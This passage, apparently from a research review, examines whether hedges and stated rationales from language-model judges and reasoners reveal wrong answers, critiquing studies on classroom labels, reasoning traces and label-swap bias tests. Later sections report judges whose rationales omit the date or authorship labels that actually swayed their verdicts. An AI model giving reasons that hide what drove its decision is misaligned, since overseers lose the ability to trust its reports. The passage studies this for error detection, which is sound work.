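That is a real improvement on always choosing the larger class, which would be correct only 54% of the time. The F1 score is less impressive, because the same strategy would have an F1 of 0.70. About half of the labels in this study were wrong, a very high error rate. If only 4% were wrong, and the random forest detected errors and raised false alarms at the same rates, between 13% and 18% of the labels it flagged would be wrong.

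The random forest's F1 also varied by model, from above 0.85 for GPT-5 and o3 to 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Ahtisham and colleagues suggest that Claude's reasons for right and wrong labels were more alike, and they expect errors to become harder to detect this way as models write more fluently. If F1 describes the right labels, part of the gap may simply be because Claude had fewer of them, which tends to lower F1. Vanacore and Kizilcec measured a precision of 0.44 for Claude, compared with 0.50 for GPT-5 and 0.48 for o3.

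The researchers also trained a separate random forest for each move. Their F1 scores were 0.86 for Pressing for Accuracy, 0.78 for Restating, 0.48 for Pressing for Reasoning and 0.46 for Getting Students to Relate. The general program had scored only 0.15 on Getting Students to Relate. Some of the figures conflict. A chart caption gives about 0.93 for Pressing for Accuracy, apparently for the general program, which would mean the specialised one did worse. The same caption gives 350 labels for Getting Students to Relate, while the text gives 1,918. The smaller number may refer to the test set, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

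These scores are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report what share of each move's labels were correct. A program that marked every label as correct would have an F1 of 0.86 on a move where 75% of the labels were correct, and 0.46 on a move where 30% were.

### The words that accompanied wrong labels

The researchers measured hedging with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a program that counts words in psychological categories. They compared how many words per 100 fell into these categories in the reasons given for right and wrong labels.

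| Category | Right labels | Wrong labels | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tentative ("might", "could", "possibly") | Lower | Higher | below 0.001 |
| Insight ("think", "realize", "know") | Lower | Higher | below 0.001 |
| Causal ("because", "therefore") | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.015 |
| Contrast ("but", "however", "except") | 1.63 | 1.74 | 0.212 |

The paper shows the densities of tentative and insight words only as bars in a chart. Its abstract gives a fivefold difference for hedging and a twofold difference for insight words. The difference in contrast words could easily be chance, so searching these short rationales for "but" and "however" would not have helped find errors.

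Most wrong labels may have come without a hedge, even with a fivefold difference in density. The paper gives only one typical length in numbers, about 22 words for correct reasons about Getting Students to Relate. At that length, 0.18 causal words per 100 means one causal word in every 25 reasons, and 0.12 means one in every 38, so at least 96% of such reasons would contain no causal word. The chart's caption nevertheless calls causal language "the primary predictor of correctness".

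Hedges could be rare in the reasons models give for labels. Suppose that 10% of the reasons for wrong labels contain a hedge and 2% of the reasons for right ones do. If half of all labels are wrong, five out of six hedged reasons belong to wrong labels, so labels with hedged reasons are worth reviewing. But 90% of the wrong labels have no hedge, and the AUROC for detecting wrong labels by their hedges is only 0.54. In question answering, *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found hedges in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, with an AUROC of 0.56.

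Reasons for wrong labels were also longer for most moves. The exception was Getting Students to Relate, where reasons for right labels were longer. Ahtisham and colleagues point out that a good explanation of this move has to mention the teacher and two students. An operator who treated long reasons as a sign of error for every label would therefore be misled about this move.

### Whose doubt the hedges expressed

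The paper introduces its argument with a reason Gemini gave for a wrong label. Gemini wrote that the teacher was rewording a student's question to clarify that a measurement "might not be the whole volume", because the object was floating.

In Gemini's reason, "might not be" expresses uncertainty about the volume of a floating object, which was part of the idea the teacher was discussing. Ahtisham and colleagues take the phrase as a sign of the model's own uncertainty, but Gemini stated without hedging that the teacher "rephrases the student's question". The reason also contains "because", which the study associates with right labels.

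The paper includes six more reasons for wrong labels, one for each move. Only one, which says the teacher suggests that "dis" might mean "wrong", contains a tentative word from the study's examples. Here too, the doubt is about the lesson's subject. Seven examples are too few to show how often this happened across 30,300 reasons, but counting words would include all such cases as the model's own hedging. The reasons for wrong labels might therefore contain more hedges only because tentative classroom talk is harder to label. Counting the hedges in the teachers' utterances too would have tested this.

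Insight words have the same problem. The paper says a model uses them, as in "I think" and "I realize", to narrate its own thoughts and fill space when it has no clear argument. But in the reasons the paper prints, these words refer to the students' thinking rather than the model's. The explanation for one wrong Pressing for Reasoning label said the teacher was asking students about "their thinking", and the explanation for a correct one quoted the teacher's question "How do you know".

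The random forest may have been trained without the most common hedges. Before training, the researchers removed English stop words, very common words that such programs often ignore, but they don't say which list they used. The built-in English list in scikit-learn, a software library whose setting names appear in the paper, includes "might", "could", "may", "perhaps" and "seems". It also includes "not" and "because", which the paper mentions as useful to the programs, so the researchers may have used a different list. If they used scikit-learn's list, those five hedges contributed nothing to the accuracy of 81.1%.

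### Recognising the label instead of the error

The words in a reason often reveal which label the model chose. For example, "verbatim" suggests Restating, and "classmate" suggests Getting Students to Relate. If models are much more often right about some moves than others, a program can predict whether a label is right fairly well by recognising the move and learning its error rate.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives 500 labels of Pressing for Accuracy, of which 90% are right, and 500 of Pressing for Reasoning, of which 20% are right. A program could identify the label from words in the reason, such as "precise" or "justify", and then classify every Accuracy label as right and every Reasoning label as wrong. It would be correct 85% of the time, better than the random forest, without having learned anything about how good each reason is.

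Models did differ in this way on the real data. Vanacore and Kizilcec found moderate to substantial agreement with the experts on Pressing for Accuracy, Restating and Getting Students to Relate, but mostly poor or fair agreement on the other three moves. An operator already knows which label the judge gave, so reading the reason is worthwhile only if it predicts errors better than the label's usual error rate does. Ahtisham and colleagues report no comparison with a program given only the label and the model's name. They also don't add the hedging rate to such a program, which would test hedging directly.

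The separate programs for each move partly answer this objection, because each one handles only a single label. The words still carried some signal about whether that label was right. For Restating, "verbatim", "repeats" and "exactly" accompanied right labels, while "clarify", "rephrase" and "confirm" accompanied wrong ones. One wrong Restating label came with the explanation that the teacher repeated part of what a student said, "changing the words". By definition, a restatement keeps the words the same, so the explanation contradicts its own label, a verdict mismatch that contains no hedge.

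A second model that checks reasons against verdicts, as in Jin and Chen's study, could find such cases if it also had the label's definition. A reviewer could then see what is wrong with the label, whereas a count of hedges only suggests that something might be wrong.

### Repeated utterances and the size of the test

Several models labelled each utterance, so it matters whether all the reasons for an utterance went into the same set, training or test. The February preprint describes a random split that balanced right and wrong labels but doesn't mention keeping each utterance's reasons together. In the version published by the Educational Data Mining conference, Ahtisham and colleagues add that no transcript contributed to both sets.

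The scores are identical in the two versions, so the preprint probably left out this detail. The size of the test set also fits that explanation. It contains 6,110 reasons, while an exact fifth would be 6,060, and a split that keeps whole transcripts together would usually be slightly off.

But a fifth of 63 transcripts is only about 13. The paper gives a margin of ±0.009 for the random forest's F1, roughly what 6,110 unrelated reasons would produce. Reasons about the same lesson resemble one another, so the true margin is probably wider. The p-values may also be too low, because the paper describes no correction for repeated utterances or lessons. This matters most for causal words, whose p-value of 0.015 might not stay significant after such a correction. The results for tentative and insight words are less at risk, but all three results pool four models and six moves, and the paper doesn't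 show whether the pattern holds within each model or move.

### Prediction without faithfulness

Ahtisham and colleagues anticipate the objection that a model may invent its reasons after choosing a label. They don't assume that rationales are faithful, but argue that a rationale can still be diagnostic.

This is a good reply for prediction. If the random forest can sort right labels from wrong ones in lessons it has not seen, an operator can use it without knowing why the models wrote what they did. But the reply doesn't support the paper's explanations of the pattern. Word counts alone can't establish what was happening in a model, including whether it hedges when it is guessing.

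Without a proven mechanism, it is also harder to know where else the method would work. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only mathematics lessons and a single style of prompt, and that other prompts might change how doubt appears in the reasons. Someone whose judge compares essays should therefore not reuse the study's word list or expect the same accuracy.

### Contradictions in judges' rationales

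*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for model judges, also examined judges' rationales directly, though its clearest results concern contradictions, not hedges. People assessed 130 rationales in each language, about half of which accompanied wrong verdicts, and flagged reasoning that contradicted the stated conclusion in only 1.8% of them. Even if all of these accompanied wrong verdicts, contradictions would have revealed fewer than 4% of the wrong verdicts in the sample. That is close to the upper limit for GPT-4o's wrong rejections in Jin and Chen's study of code review.

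The human reviewers chose "Can't tell" for another 7.7% of the rationales, and they noted ungrammatical text in Norwegian and Urdu. Vague or garbled rationales were therefore more common than contradictory ones, and an operator who works in several languages should record the two kinds separately.

*PRIMEAPE* also tested whether a program that estimates if one text implies another could recover the verdict from a rationale. When the program gave its most likely verdict a probability of at least 0.5, that verdict matched the human readers' on 83.6% of rationales. Otherwise, it matched on 60.5%. Using such a program to look for mismatches would probably produce many more false alarms than real ones, because its verdict differed from the readers' on about 16% of even the clearer rationales, while people found contradictions in 1.8%. Having a person confirm each mismatch before treating it as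 evidence against the verdict would be more sensible.

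## Hedging and error in question answering and mathematics

Researchers have studied hedging more often in models that answer questions than in models that judge answers, and some of these question-answering studies cover thousands of long reasoning traces. Most of the question-answering studies find more hedges in wrong answers than in right ones, but the difference is often small and varies with the task, the model and the kind of text.

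### Hedges in short factual answers

*Wrong with Confidence* tested five downloadable models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, on 142 factual questions. Each question had a complete version and one that left out a key detail. For example, a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The researchers turned the models' reasoning off or set it as low as possible, and studied only the final answers.

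Two raters marked the answers right or wrong and sorted their wording into three levels: hedged ("I think", "might"), assertive ("definitely"), and a middle level for plain statements and milder words such as "likely". In about a third of the cases where a detail was missing, the models asked for it or declined to answer. That left roughly 1,170 attempted answers. Hedges appeared in 24.7% of the wrong ones and 11.1% of the right ones.

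Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%). But 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge, ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super, and hedging predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.56.

Harder questions don't seem to explain the whole difference. In a statistical model that gave each question and each language model its own baseline, the odds of a hedge were 2.45 times as high in wrong answers as in right ones. The raw counts give a similar ratio, about 2.6.

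The incomplete questions test more directly whether models signal a guess, since a model can only answer one by guessing whom or what it is about. Hedges appeared in 27.3% of wrong answers to these questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Only 5.7% of the attempts mentioned the missing detail or stated an assumption about it. Similarly, when a marking scheme has no rule for missing citations, a judge might settle on one reading of the scheme and write as if the scheme were clear.

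The raters' first ratings of the wording agreed only moderately, so they reread the definitions and rated it again. They had also marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, including one that began "I'm not sure which team you're referring to". The researchers reclassified 247 replies that only asked for clarification or declined to answer. Otherwise, many of these would have counted as hedged wrong answers, and hedging would have seemed to predict errors better than it did. An operator should likewise keep a judge's refusals and requests for information separate from its wrong verdicts.

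### Hedging rates in long traces

*Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2025) measured hedging rates in full reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models worked on Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 mathematics problems, and on about 2,000 open-ended questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering many subjects.

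| Questions | Model | Accuracy | Correlation between hedging rate and accuracy | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | DeepSeek-R1 | 72.5% | −0.24 | 0.65 |
| Omni-MATH | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.1% | −0.14 | 0.59 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | DeepSeek-R1 | 8.6% | −0.10 | 0.60 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.2% | −0.04 | 0.54 |

The last column is a rough conversion that does not appear in the paper. It assumes that hedging rates follow bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers. If $r$ is the correlation and $p$ the accuracy, the averages of the two curves are $d$ standard deviations apart, and

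$$d = \frac{|r|}{\sqrt{p(1-p)(1-r^2)}}, \qquad \mathrm{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The conversion matters because a correlation shrinks when one outcome is rare. DeepSeek-R1's −0.10 on Humanity's Last Exam looks weaker than Claude's −0.14 on Omni-MATH, but it represents about the same separation. Claude's −0.04 could be chance.

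The median hedging rate was about 10% on Omni-MATH and 20% on Humanity's Last Exam. Because the models hedged more on the harder test, pooling the two would have exaggerated how well hedging predicts errors.

The list of hedges probably weakened the results somewhat, because it includes "would", "should" and "almost", which often express no doubt in mathematics. For example, "then x would be negative" states a consequence.

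Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones have surpassed their scores. The study is still useful for its method and the rough size of the effect, but its figures are not suitable as estimates for a current judge.

### Why "guess" and "stuck" did better than ordinary hedges

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues also looked at individual words. For each word, they divided the accuracy of the traces containing it by the average accuracy for that model and test. A value below 1 means that traces with the word were wrong more often than average.

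| Word | Average over the four sets | DeepSeek-R1 on Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|
| "guess" | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| "stuck" | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| "likely" | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| "possibly" | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| "could" | 0.91 | 0.87 |

When DeepSeek-R1 wrote "guess" on Omni-MATH, its answer was right only about 30% of the time. One likely reason is that "guess" and "stuck" describe how the attempt is going. A model that writes "I'm stuck" has no working method, and one that writes "I'll guess" is about to answer without a derivation. But "could" often just introduces an option, as in "we could substitute here". Similarly, the hedges in the invented judgement were about the dates, not the choice between answers.

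Common words also can't score very low on this measure. Suppose 90% of DeepSeek-R1's Omni-MATH traces contain a given word. Even if every trace without it is right, the traces with it must be right about 69% of the time to produce the overall accuracy of 72.5%, so the word can't score below 0.96. A rarer word such as "stuck" can score lower.

Trace length also has some influence on which words go with lower accuracy. The paper's list of such words includes "be" and "not", neither of which expresses doubt. Longer traces contain a wider range of words, and on Omni-MATH they were also wrong more often. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by about 6% for every extra 1,000 words.

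The 25 words in the researchers' predictor include "four" and "positions", which probably reflect the problem's topic. Problems about arranging or counting things often mention positions, and both models did worst on discrete mathematics, which includes such problems. DeepSeek-R1 got 58% right and Claude 55%. Traces that contained "position" or "positions" had almost exactly the same accuracy, so the word may only indicate the type of problem.

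### The five-word rule

The simplest predictor in the paper marks an answer as wrong if its trace contains any of the five words most strongly linked to wrong answers: "complexity", "guess", "stuck", "hard" and "involved". Vanhoyweghen and colleagues compared this rule with the models' self-reported confidence, using test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

| | Omni-MATH | Humanity's Last Exam |
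|---|---|---|
| Matthews coefficient, five-word rule | 0.305 | 0.215 |
| Matthews coefficient, reported confidence | 0.065 | 0.085 |
| Wrong answers that the rule flagged | 61% | 66% |
| Right answers that the rule flagged | 31% | 44% |

At the models' actual error rates, about 45% of the answers flagged on Omni-MATH would be wrong, compared with 29% of all answers. That could help someone choose which answers to check. On Humanity's Last Exam, the rule would barely help, because 94% of flagged answers would be wrong, compared with 91% of all answers.

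The comparison puts reported confidence at a disadvantage. The main text describes a threshold, but the appendix describes a weighted coin flip, in which an answer with 90% confidence has a 90% chance of being counted as right. Because the models nearly always reported high confidence, this method marked only one of the 140 test answers from Humanity's Last Exam as wrong. A threshold chosen on training data, such as 95%, could have separated answers with 90% confidence from those with 100%. The results therefore don't show how much better the words predict errors than reported confidence does.

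The choice of words is a more general problem. The researchers ranked the words using both models' responses to both sets of questions, and they describe no separate data for choosing them, so the answers in the test sets had already influenced the selection. Training on one set and testing on the other doesn't fix this, because both sets contributed to the ranking. The resulting bias is probably small on Omni-MATH, where each model answered thousands of problems. It may be larger on Humanity's Last Exam, where right answers were so rare that the interval for "guess" in DeepSeek-R1's traces runs from 0.40 to 0.98.

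A small neural network that used all 25 words did slightly better than the rule, with a Matthews coefficient of 0.354 on Omni-MATH and 0.229 on Humanity's Last Exam. Adding the overall hedging rate did not significantly improve its accuracy, so which words appeared was evidently more useful than how many sentences contained a hedge.

*SELFDOUBT* (2026) builds its word lists without using any answers. It takes 90 traces from a model and keeps phrases of up to three words that appear in at least nine of them. A second program compares the meaning of each phrase with known hedges and known expressions of checking, and drops any phrase that isn't clearly closer to one group. An operator could do the same with a judge's past traces before anyone labels a verdict, so every labelled verdict would still be available for testing.

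### Whether hedges follow the model's confidence

If a model hedges because it is unsure, the same hedge should indicate a similar level of confidence each time. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by generating more responses to the same question and counting how many contradicted the sentence. If $K$ is the number of extra responses and $k(s)$ the number that contradict sentence $s$, the confidence behind a marker $E$ is the average over the $S$ sentences that contain it:

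$$\mathrm{MIC}(E) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s\,\ni\,E}\left(1 - \frac{k(s)}{K}\right)$$

Suppose a model writes "I think it was 1914" and three of ten further responses give another year. That sentence has a confidence of 0.7, which counts toward the average for "I think".

Within one dataset, the average confidence behind a marker was fairly stable. An average estimated on some questions missed the confidence on other questions by 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When the average was applied to other datasets, the error was larger for every model, from 0.12 to 0.29, with GPT-5's rising from 0.11 to 0.26. For several models, the confidence behind a marker also tended to be higher on datasets where the model was more accurate, so "perhaps" could mean less doubt on an easy task than on a hard one.

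The models were better at separating hedged sentences from unhedged ones than at separating one hedge from another. Liu and Cohan ranked the markers by confidence on each dataset, counting the absence of a hedge as a marker, and measured how well the rankings agreed. When they left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Among the models in the paper's main comparison, only Qwen3-1.7B's stayed about the same. For a judge, this favours recording only whether a sentence contains a hedge over using a scale on which "perhaps" counts as more doubtful than "probably".

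The study prompted models to use at most one marker per sentence and discarded sentences with more, so it doesn't cover nested hedges. It also excludes doubts that arise during long reasoning.

Some information can be lost when a model puts a probability into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, nine models chose phrases to describe probabilities the researchers supplied. The models usually gave the same phrase for the same input, but they did not reliably give higher probabilities phrases that expressed greater likelihood. A judge could therefore have a good internal estimate of its chance of being wrong and still express it badly.

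Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, looked for phrases in reasoning traces that were associated with high or low confidence in the answer. They used nine models and 21,500 multiple-choice questions. To measure confidence, they added "So, the answer is" to the end of the reasoning and recorded the probability the model assigned to the option it chose. They then fitted a regression that predicted this probability from the phrases in the trace, and standardised the weights.

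For a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, "really stuck" had a weight of −8.76, one of the strongest signs of low confidence. For the corresponding Llama model, "perhaps" had a weight of −3.28, but "wait" (1.37) and "hmm" (0.92) went with higher confidence, which is another reason not to count backtracking words as hedges. Some words also went with higher confidence in one model and lower confidence in another. "Correct", for example, had a weight of 1.09 for Nemotron and −0.55 for Phi-4.

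To test whether the phrases affected confidence, Ozaki and colleagues told each model to avoid its five most confident phrases in one run and to use them in another. If the phrases caused overconfidence, avoiding them should reduce the calibration error and using them should increase it. For five of the nine models, both instructions reduced the calibration error. With Qwen3, it fell from 0.198 to 0.166 when the model avoided the phrases and to 0.167 when it used them. The instruction itself may have changed how the model reasoned. Avoiding the phrases reduced calibration error most for the Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, from 0.245 to 0.079, but that model's accuracy also dropped from 62.0% to 25.1%. These results don't support the paper's claim that removing the phrases improves calibration without a loss of accuracy.

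Hedges that closely match a model's confidence may still not reveal its errors, because the model may be confident in most of its wrong answers. Before any instruction about phrases, the models' probabilities for their chosen answers separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.73, and five of the nine AUROCs were below 0.57.

### Why the effect is larger in some studies

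The AUROC was 0.56 for short answers in *Wrong with Confidence* and roughly 0.54 to 0.65 for the traces that Vanhoyweghen and colleagues studied. The traces' greater length may explain some of the gap. A trace can contain hundreds of sentences, so its hedging rate can take many values, while most short answers have one hedge or none. A trace can also include failed attempts that the model leaves out of its answer.

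But the two studies used different models and questions, and they didn't count the same words as hedges. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues counted "likely", but the raters in *Wrong with Confidence* didn't. A fair comparison would count hedges in the trace and the answer from the same response. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues recorded the models' traces and also asked for a written explanation, so their data should allow this.

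A trace also contains hedges that may no longer matter, such as doubts about a method that the model abandoned. Where a hedge occurs could help to separate these from hedges that still matter. *AbductionBench* (2026) tested eight models on finding the best explanation for some evidence and divided their traces into stages. Wrong traces had more uncertainty and backtracking around the midpoint, and more unresolved contradictions from the first steps onward. Weighing evidence for an explanation is closer to judging than most mathematics is, so it would be worth recording where a judge's hedges and contradictions occur.

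Part of the link between hedging and error remains after controlling for length. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compared right and wrong attempts, controlling for the item, the model and the length of the trace. On H-ARC, a collection of abstract visual puzzles, wrong attempts had about 0.44 more hedges per 1,000 characters than right ones. On a second task the estimated difference was 0.82, but the estimate was uncertain enough that the true difference could be zero. *Know When to Stop* (2026) found that a small Nemotron model's wrong traces on AIME competition problems repeated calculations and contradicted themselves more often than its right traces of similar length.

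The subject of the questions can matter more than any of this. In *CoRA*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a simple program to predict from surface features of a trace's wording whether the answer was right. The table gives the program's AUROC for three models, before any further training, on math word problems (MathQA), medical exam questions (MedQA) and elementary science questions (OpenBookQA).

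| Model | MathQA | MedQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.820 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.665 | 0.552 | 0.495 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.694 | 0.537 | 0.560 |

Xiong and colleagues suggest that answers in medicine and science depend more on knowledge that the wording doesn't reveal. A failed calculation often leaves signs in the text, such as a result that matches none of the options, but a model that has learned a false fact can state it fluently.

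### Applying the results to a judge

A judge that works through a calculation to mark it resembles the models on MathQA. Comparing two historical essays relies more on knowledge, so a judge's wording there may reveal as little as the models' wording did on MedQA. This comparison is a guess, because none of these studies tested hedging in judges' reasons. Ahtisham and colleagues' study of classroom labels is still the closest evidence.

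The results apply to a judge only if its hedges are about its verdict. A model answering a question mostly hedges about its own answer or the steps towards it. If most of a judge's hedges are instead about the answers it is evaluating, as in the invented judgement, the correlations from mathematics are weak evidence about that judge.

Most of these questions also had one correct answer, whereas a judge's hedges may reflect disagreement among experts. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models labelled the reasoning in court opinions and could answer that it was too hard to say. The models were less certain on questions where the human annotators agreed less. Lail shows that the total spread in a judge's predicted labels is the sum of its ignorance about the experts' views and the experts' real disagreement. Ranking verdicts by this total therefore mixes cases where the judge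 lacks knowledge with cases where experts disagree. More expert labels can correct only the judge's ignorance.

Results from full reasoning traces don't apply to short rationales or summaries, so the type of text also has to match. Liu and Cohan's results are another reason to retest a judge on each new task.

Retraining a judge can also change how well its wording predicts whether it is right. When Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 on MathQA with rewards only for right answers, the AUROC from its wording fell from 0.665 to 0.592. When they also rewarded confidence that the reasons supported, it was 0.741. A steady hedging rate does not show that a judge is as reliable as before. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), researchers trained a model on another model's medical reasoning. Its answers became more accurate, but its reasoning contained more factual errors, while its overall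 hedging barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.42. Hedges still marked the less reliable claims within each trace, so a reader could have used them to find the weakest claims, but not to tell that the unhedged claims had also become less reliable.

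## Whether the reasons show what drove the verdict

An operator can use hedges to find wrong verdicts without knowing what caused them, but needs to know the cause to correct the judge or to predict which errors it will make without hedging. The judge's stated reasons may leave out what decided the verdict. To check, researchers change a detail that should not affect the verdict and see whether the verdict changes. If it does, the detail influenced the verdict, and faithful reasons should mention it.

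### Swapping a label

Researchers call such a detail a cue. It is often a label saying who wrote each answer or when. The test runs the judge twice on the same two answers in the same order. In the first run, Answer A is labeled "new" and Answer B is labeled "old", and in the second run the labels are swapped. A judge that ignores the labels will give the same verdict both times.

Suppose we swap the labels in the invented judgement, and the judge picks the answer labelled "new" both times and each time writes only about 1912 and 1914. The label decided the verdict, but the judge never mentioned it. If one answer is better, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, so swapping the labels can expose an error even when nobody knows which verdict is right.

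Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, ran this test on GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit explanations for lay readers, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative writing test set. The table shows how often each judge chose the first text of a pair when that text was labelled 2025 and when it was labelled 1950.

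| Texts | Judge | First text "new" | First text "old" | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELI5 | GPT-4o | 72% | 42% | 30 points |
| ELI5 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 58% | 42% | 16 points |
| LitBench | GPT-4o | 77% | 61% | 16 points |
| LitBench | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 77% | 73% | 4 points |

Authorship labels also affected the verdicts. On ELI5, GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when the labels credited it to an expert and the second to an unknown source, and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped. The judges' rationales cited qualities such as clarity and completeness, and none in any condition mentioned a label.

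The paper defines the shift as the share of verdicts that flipped, but it calculates a net difference, so flips in opposite directions cancel out. For GPT-4o on ELI5, a net shift of 30 points means that at least 30 of the 100 verdicts flipped, and the two selection rates allow as many as 86. The smallest shifts could be chance. Even if only four verdicts flipped, all four would go the same way by chance one time in eight.

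The set-up also made the rationales unlikely to mention the labels. The judge had to give its verdict before its reason, and it was prompted to say why the chosen response was better, which encourages a list of that response's merits rather than an account of how the judge chose. A judge might also reasonably distrust a scientific explanation from 1950, which would make the verdict more defensible, but reasons that leave out the date would still be unfaithful.

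### Judges that mention the label

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, tested six judges with six kinds of label on the same two collections. Some of these judges did mention the labels. The table gives a few results.

| Judge | Label | Texts | Shift | Rationales that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | New or old | ELI5 | 37 points | 46% |
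| Qwen3-235B | New or old | ELI5 | 32 points | 57% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | New or old | LitBench | 71 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Educated or uneducated author | LitBench | 74 points | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Black or white author | ELI5 | −3 points | 46% |

The last row shows why searching rationales for a cue detects bias poorly. Qwen3 often mentioned the author's ethnicity, but its choices barely shifted. The date strongly influenced Claude 3 Haiku's choices, though its rationales never mentioned it. Only the swap distinguishes a cue that the judge noticed from one that changed its verdict.

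The results also varied with the kind of text. Averaged over all judges and labels, the shift was about 18 points on ELI5 and 23 on LitBench, while the share of rationales that mentioned a label was about 10% on ELI5 and 2% on LitBench. Rationales from a judge that assesses essays or stories are therefore likely to reveal less than those from a judge that checks facts. The judges in both studies are old, so these figures show that this can happen but can't be used to estimate how often it happens with a current model.

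### Labels on summaries that hardly differ

If two texts are equally good, a preference between them can't come from quality. *Faithful or Fabricated?* relied on this. Its main test set consisted of 1,000 pairs of summaries, in which one model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. Five small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, judged the pairs under five conditions:

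- **Blind:** the summaries had no labels.
- **Truth:** the labels credited candidate 1 to a language model and candidate 2 to an older program. For the paraphrases, the second label was false even here.
- **Flip:** the two labels changed places.
- **Placebo:** each summary had a credible badge that said nothing about its quality.
- **Reveal-After:** the judge decided under the Flip labels, then saw the Truth labels and decided again.

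The paper's appendix gives the verdicts of judges that simply chose a summary and added a short explanation. These are the shares that went to candidate 1:

| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% | 100% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 86% | 76% |
| Mistral-7B | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 75% | 75% |
| Zephyr-7B | 51% | 100% | 100% |

Labels clearly affected these judges' verdicts, but their presence mattered more than their meaning. If the judges had preferred whichever summary was credited to a language model, the Flip labels should have pushed the share for candidate 1 below its Blind level. It stayed above that level for all five judges, and for three of them swapping the labels made no difference. The paper's accounts of the Flip condition conflict. The appendix describes these counts as strong anchoring on the label, the main text reports almost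 none, and a table for pairs of independently written summaries shows verdicts moving 21 to 25 points towards candidate 2. The paper gives no confidence intervals.

The labels still changed the judges' verdicts when the prompt asked them to work through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. With this prompt and no labels, they called 71% to 84% of the pairs ties, which agrees fairly well with the human check. With the Truth labels, they called only 8% to 22% ties. Requiring a judge to reason first therefore doesn't guarantee that its reasons determine the verdict.

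The procedure that locked the judge's notes before scoring did much better. Ties stayed between 82% and 94%, with or without labels. In the Reveal-After condition, these judges changed 5% to 22% of their verdicts, compared with 76% to 85% for judges without locked notes. Some of those changes may have occurred because the correction itself prompted the judge to reconsider. Mistral, for example, chose candidate 1 every time under either set of labels, yet it changed its verdict in 76% of cases when the labels changed after it had decided. The success of the locked notes also depends on nearly every pair being a tie, so it is weak evidence of how the procedure would perform on pairs in which one summary is better.

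The study compared explanations too, looking only at pairs where the verdict stayed the same. It represented each explanation as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and measured the distance between explanations $x$ and $y$ as

$$\delta(x, y) = \frac{1 - \cos(x, y)}{2}$$

where $\cos$ is 1 for identical meanings. The paper reports average distances of 0.75 to 0.81 between the explanations with and without labels, and concludes that the judges substantially rewrote their reasons. Those distances would need a cosine between −0.5 and −0.62, which is implausible for two explanations of the same choice. The figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, which the paper also defines. In a separate test, the researchers rewrote one summary in a more assertive tone without changing its facts. The measured distances there were much smaller, at 0.13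 to 0.18 for judges with the simple prompt, and 48% to 67% of their explanations echoed the change of tone.

### What it means when reasons omit a cue

Testing judges by swapping cues grew out of tests on question answering. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues planted hints that biased models towards an answer, and found that the models' written reasoning justified that answer without mentioning the hints. Many later studies count any such omission as unfaithful.

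Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the reasoning may only be incomplete. A short text can't list everything that influenced an answer, and it can be accurate as far as it goes. They repeated the hint test on three small models, with hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". When the hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the written reasoning omitted it. They then sampled the reasoning up to 128 times per question. If $n$ samples gave the hinted answer and $c$ of those mentioned the hint, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples mentions it is

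$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over questions. With the professor hint and 16 samples, this came close to 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B and stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. For hints hidden in formatting or metadata, more samples hardly helped.

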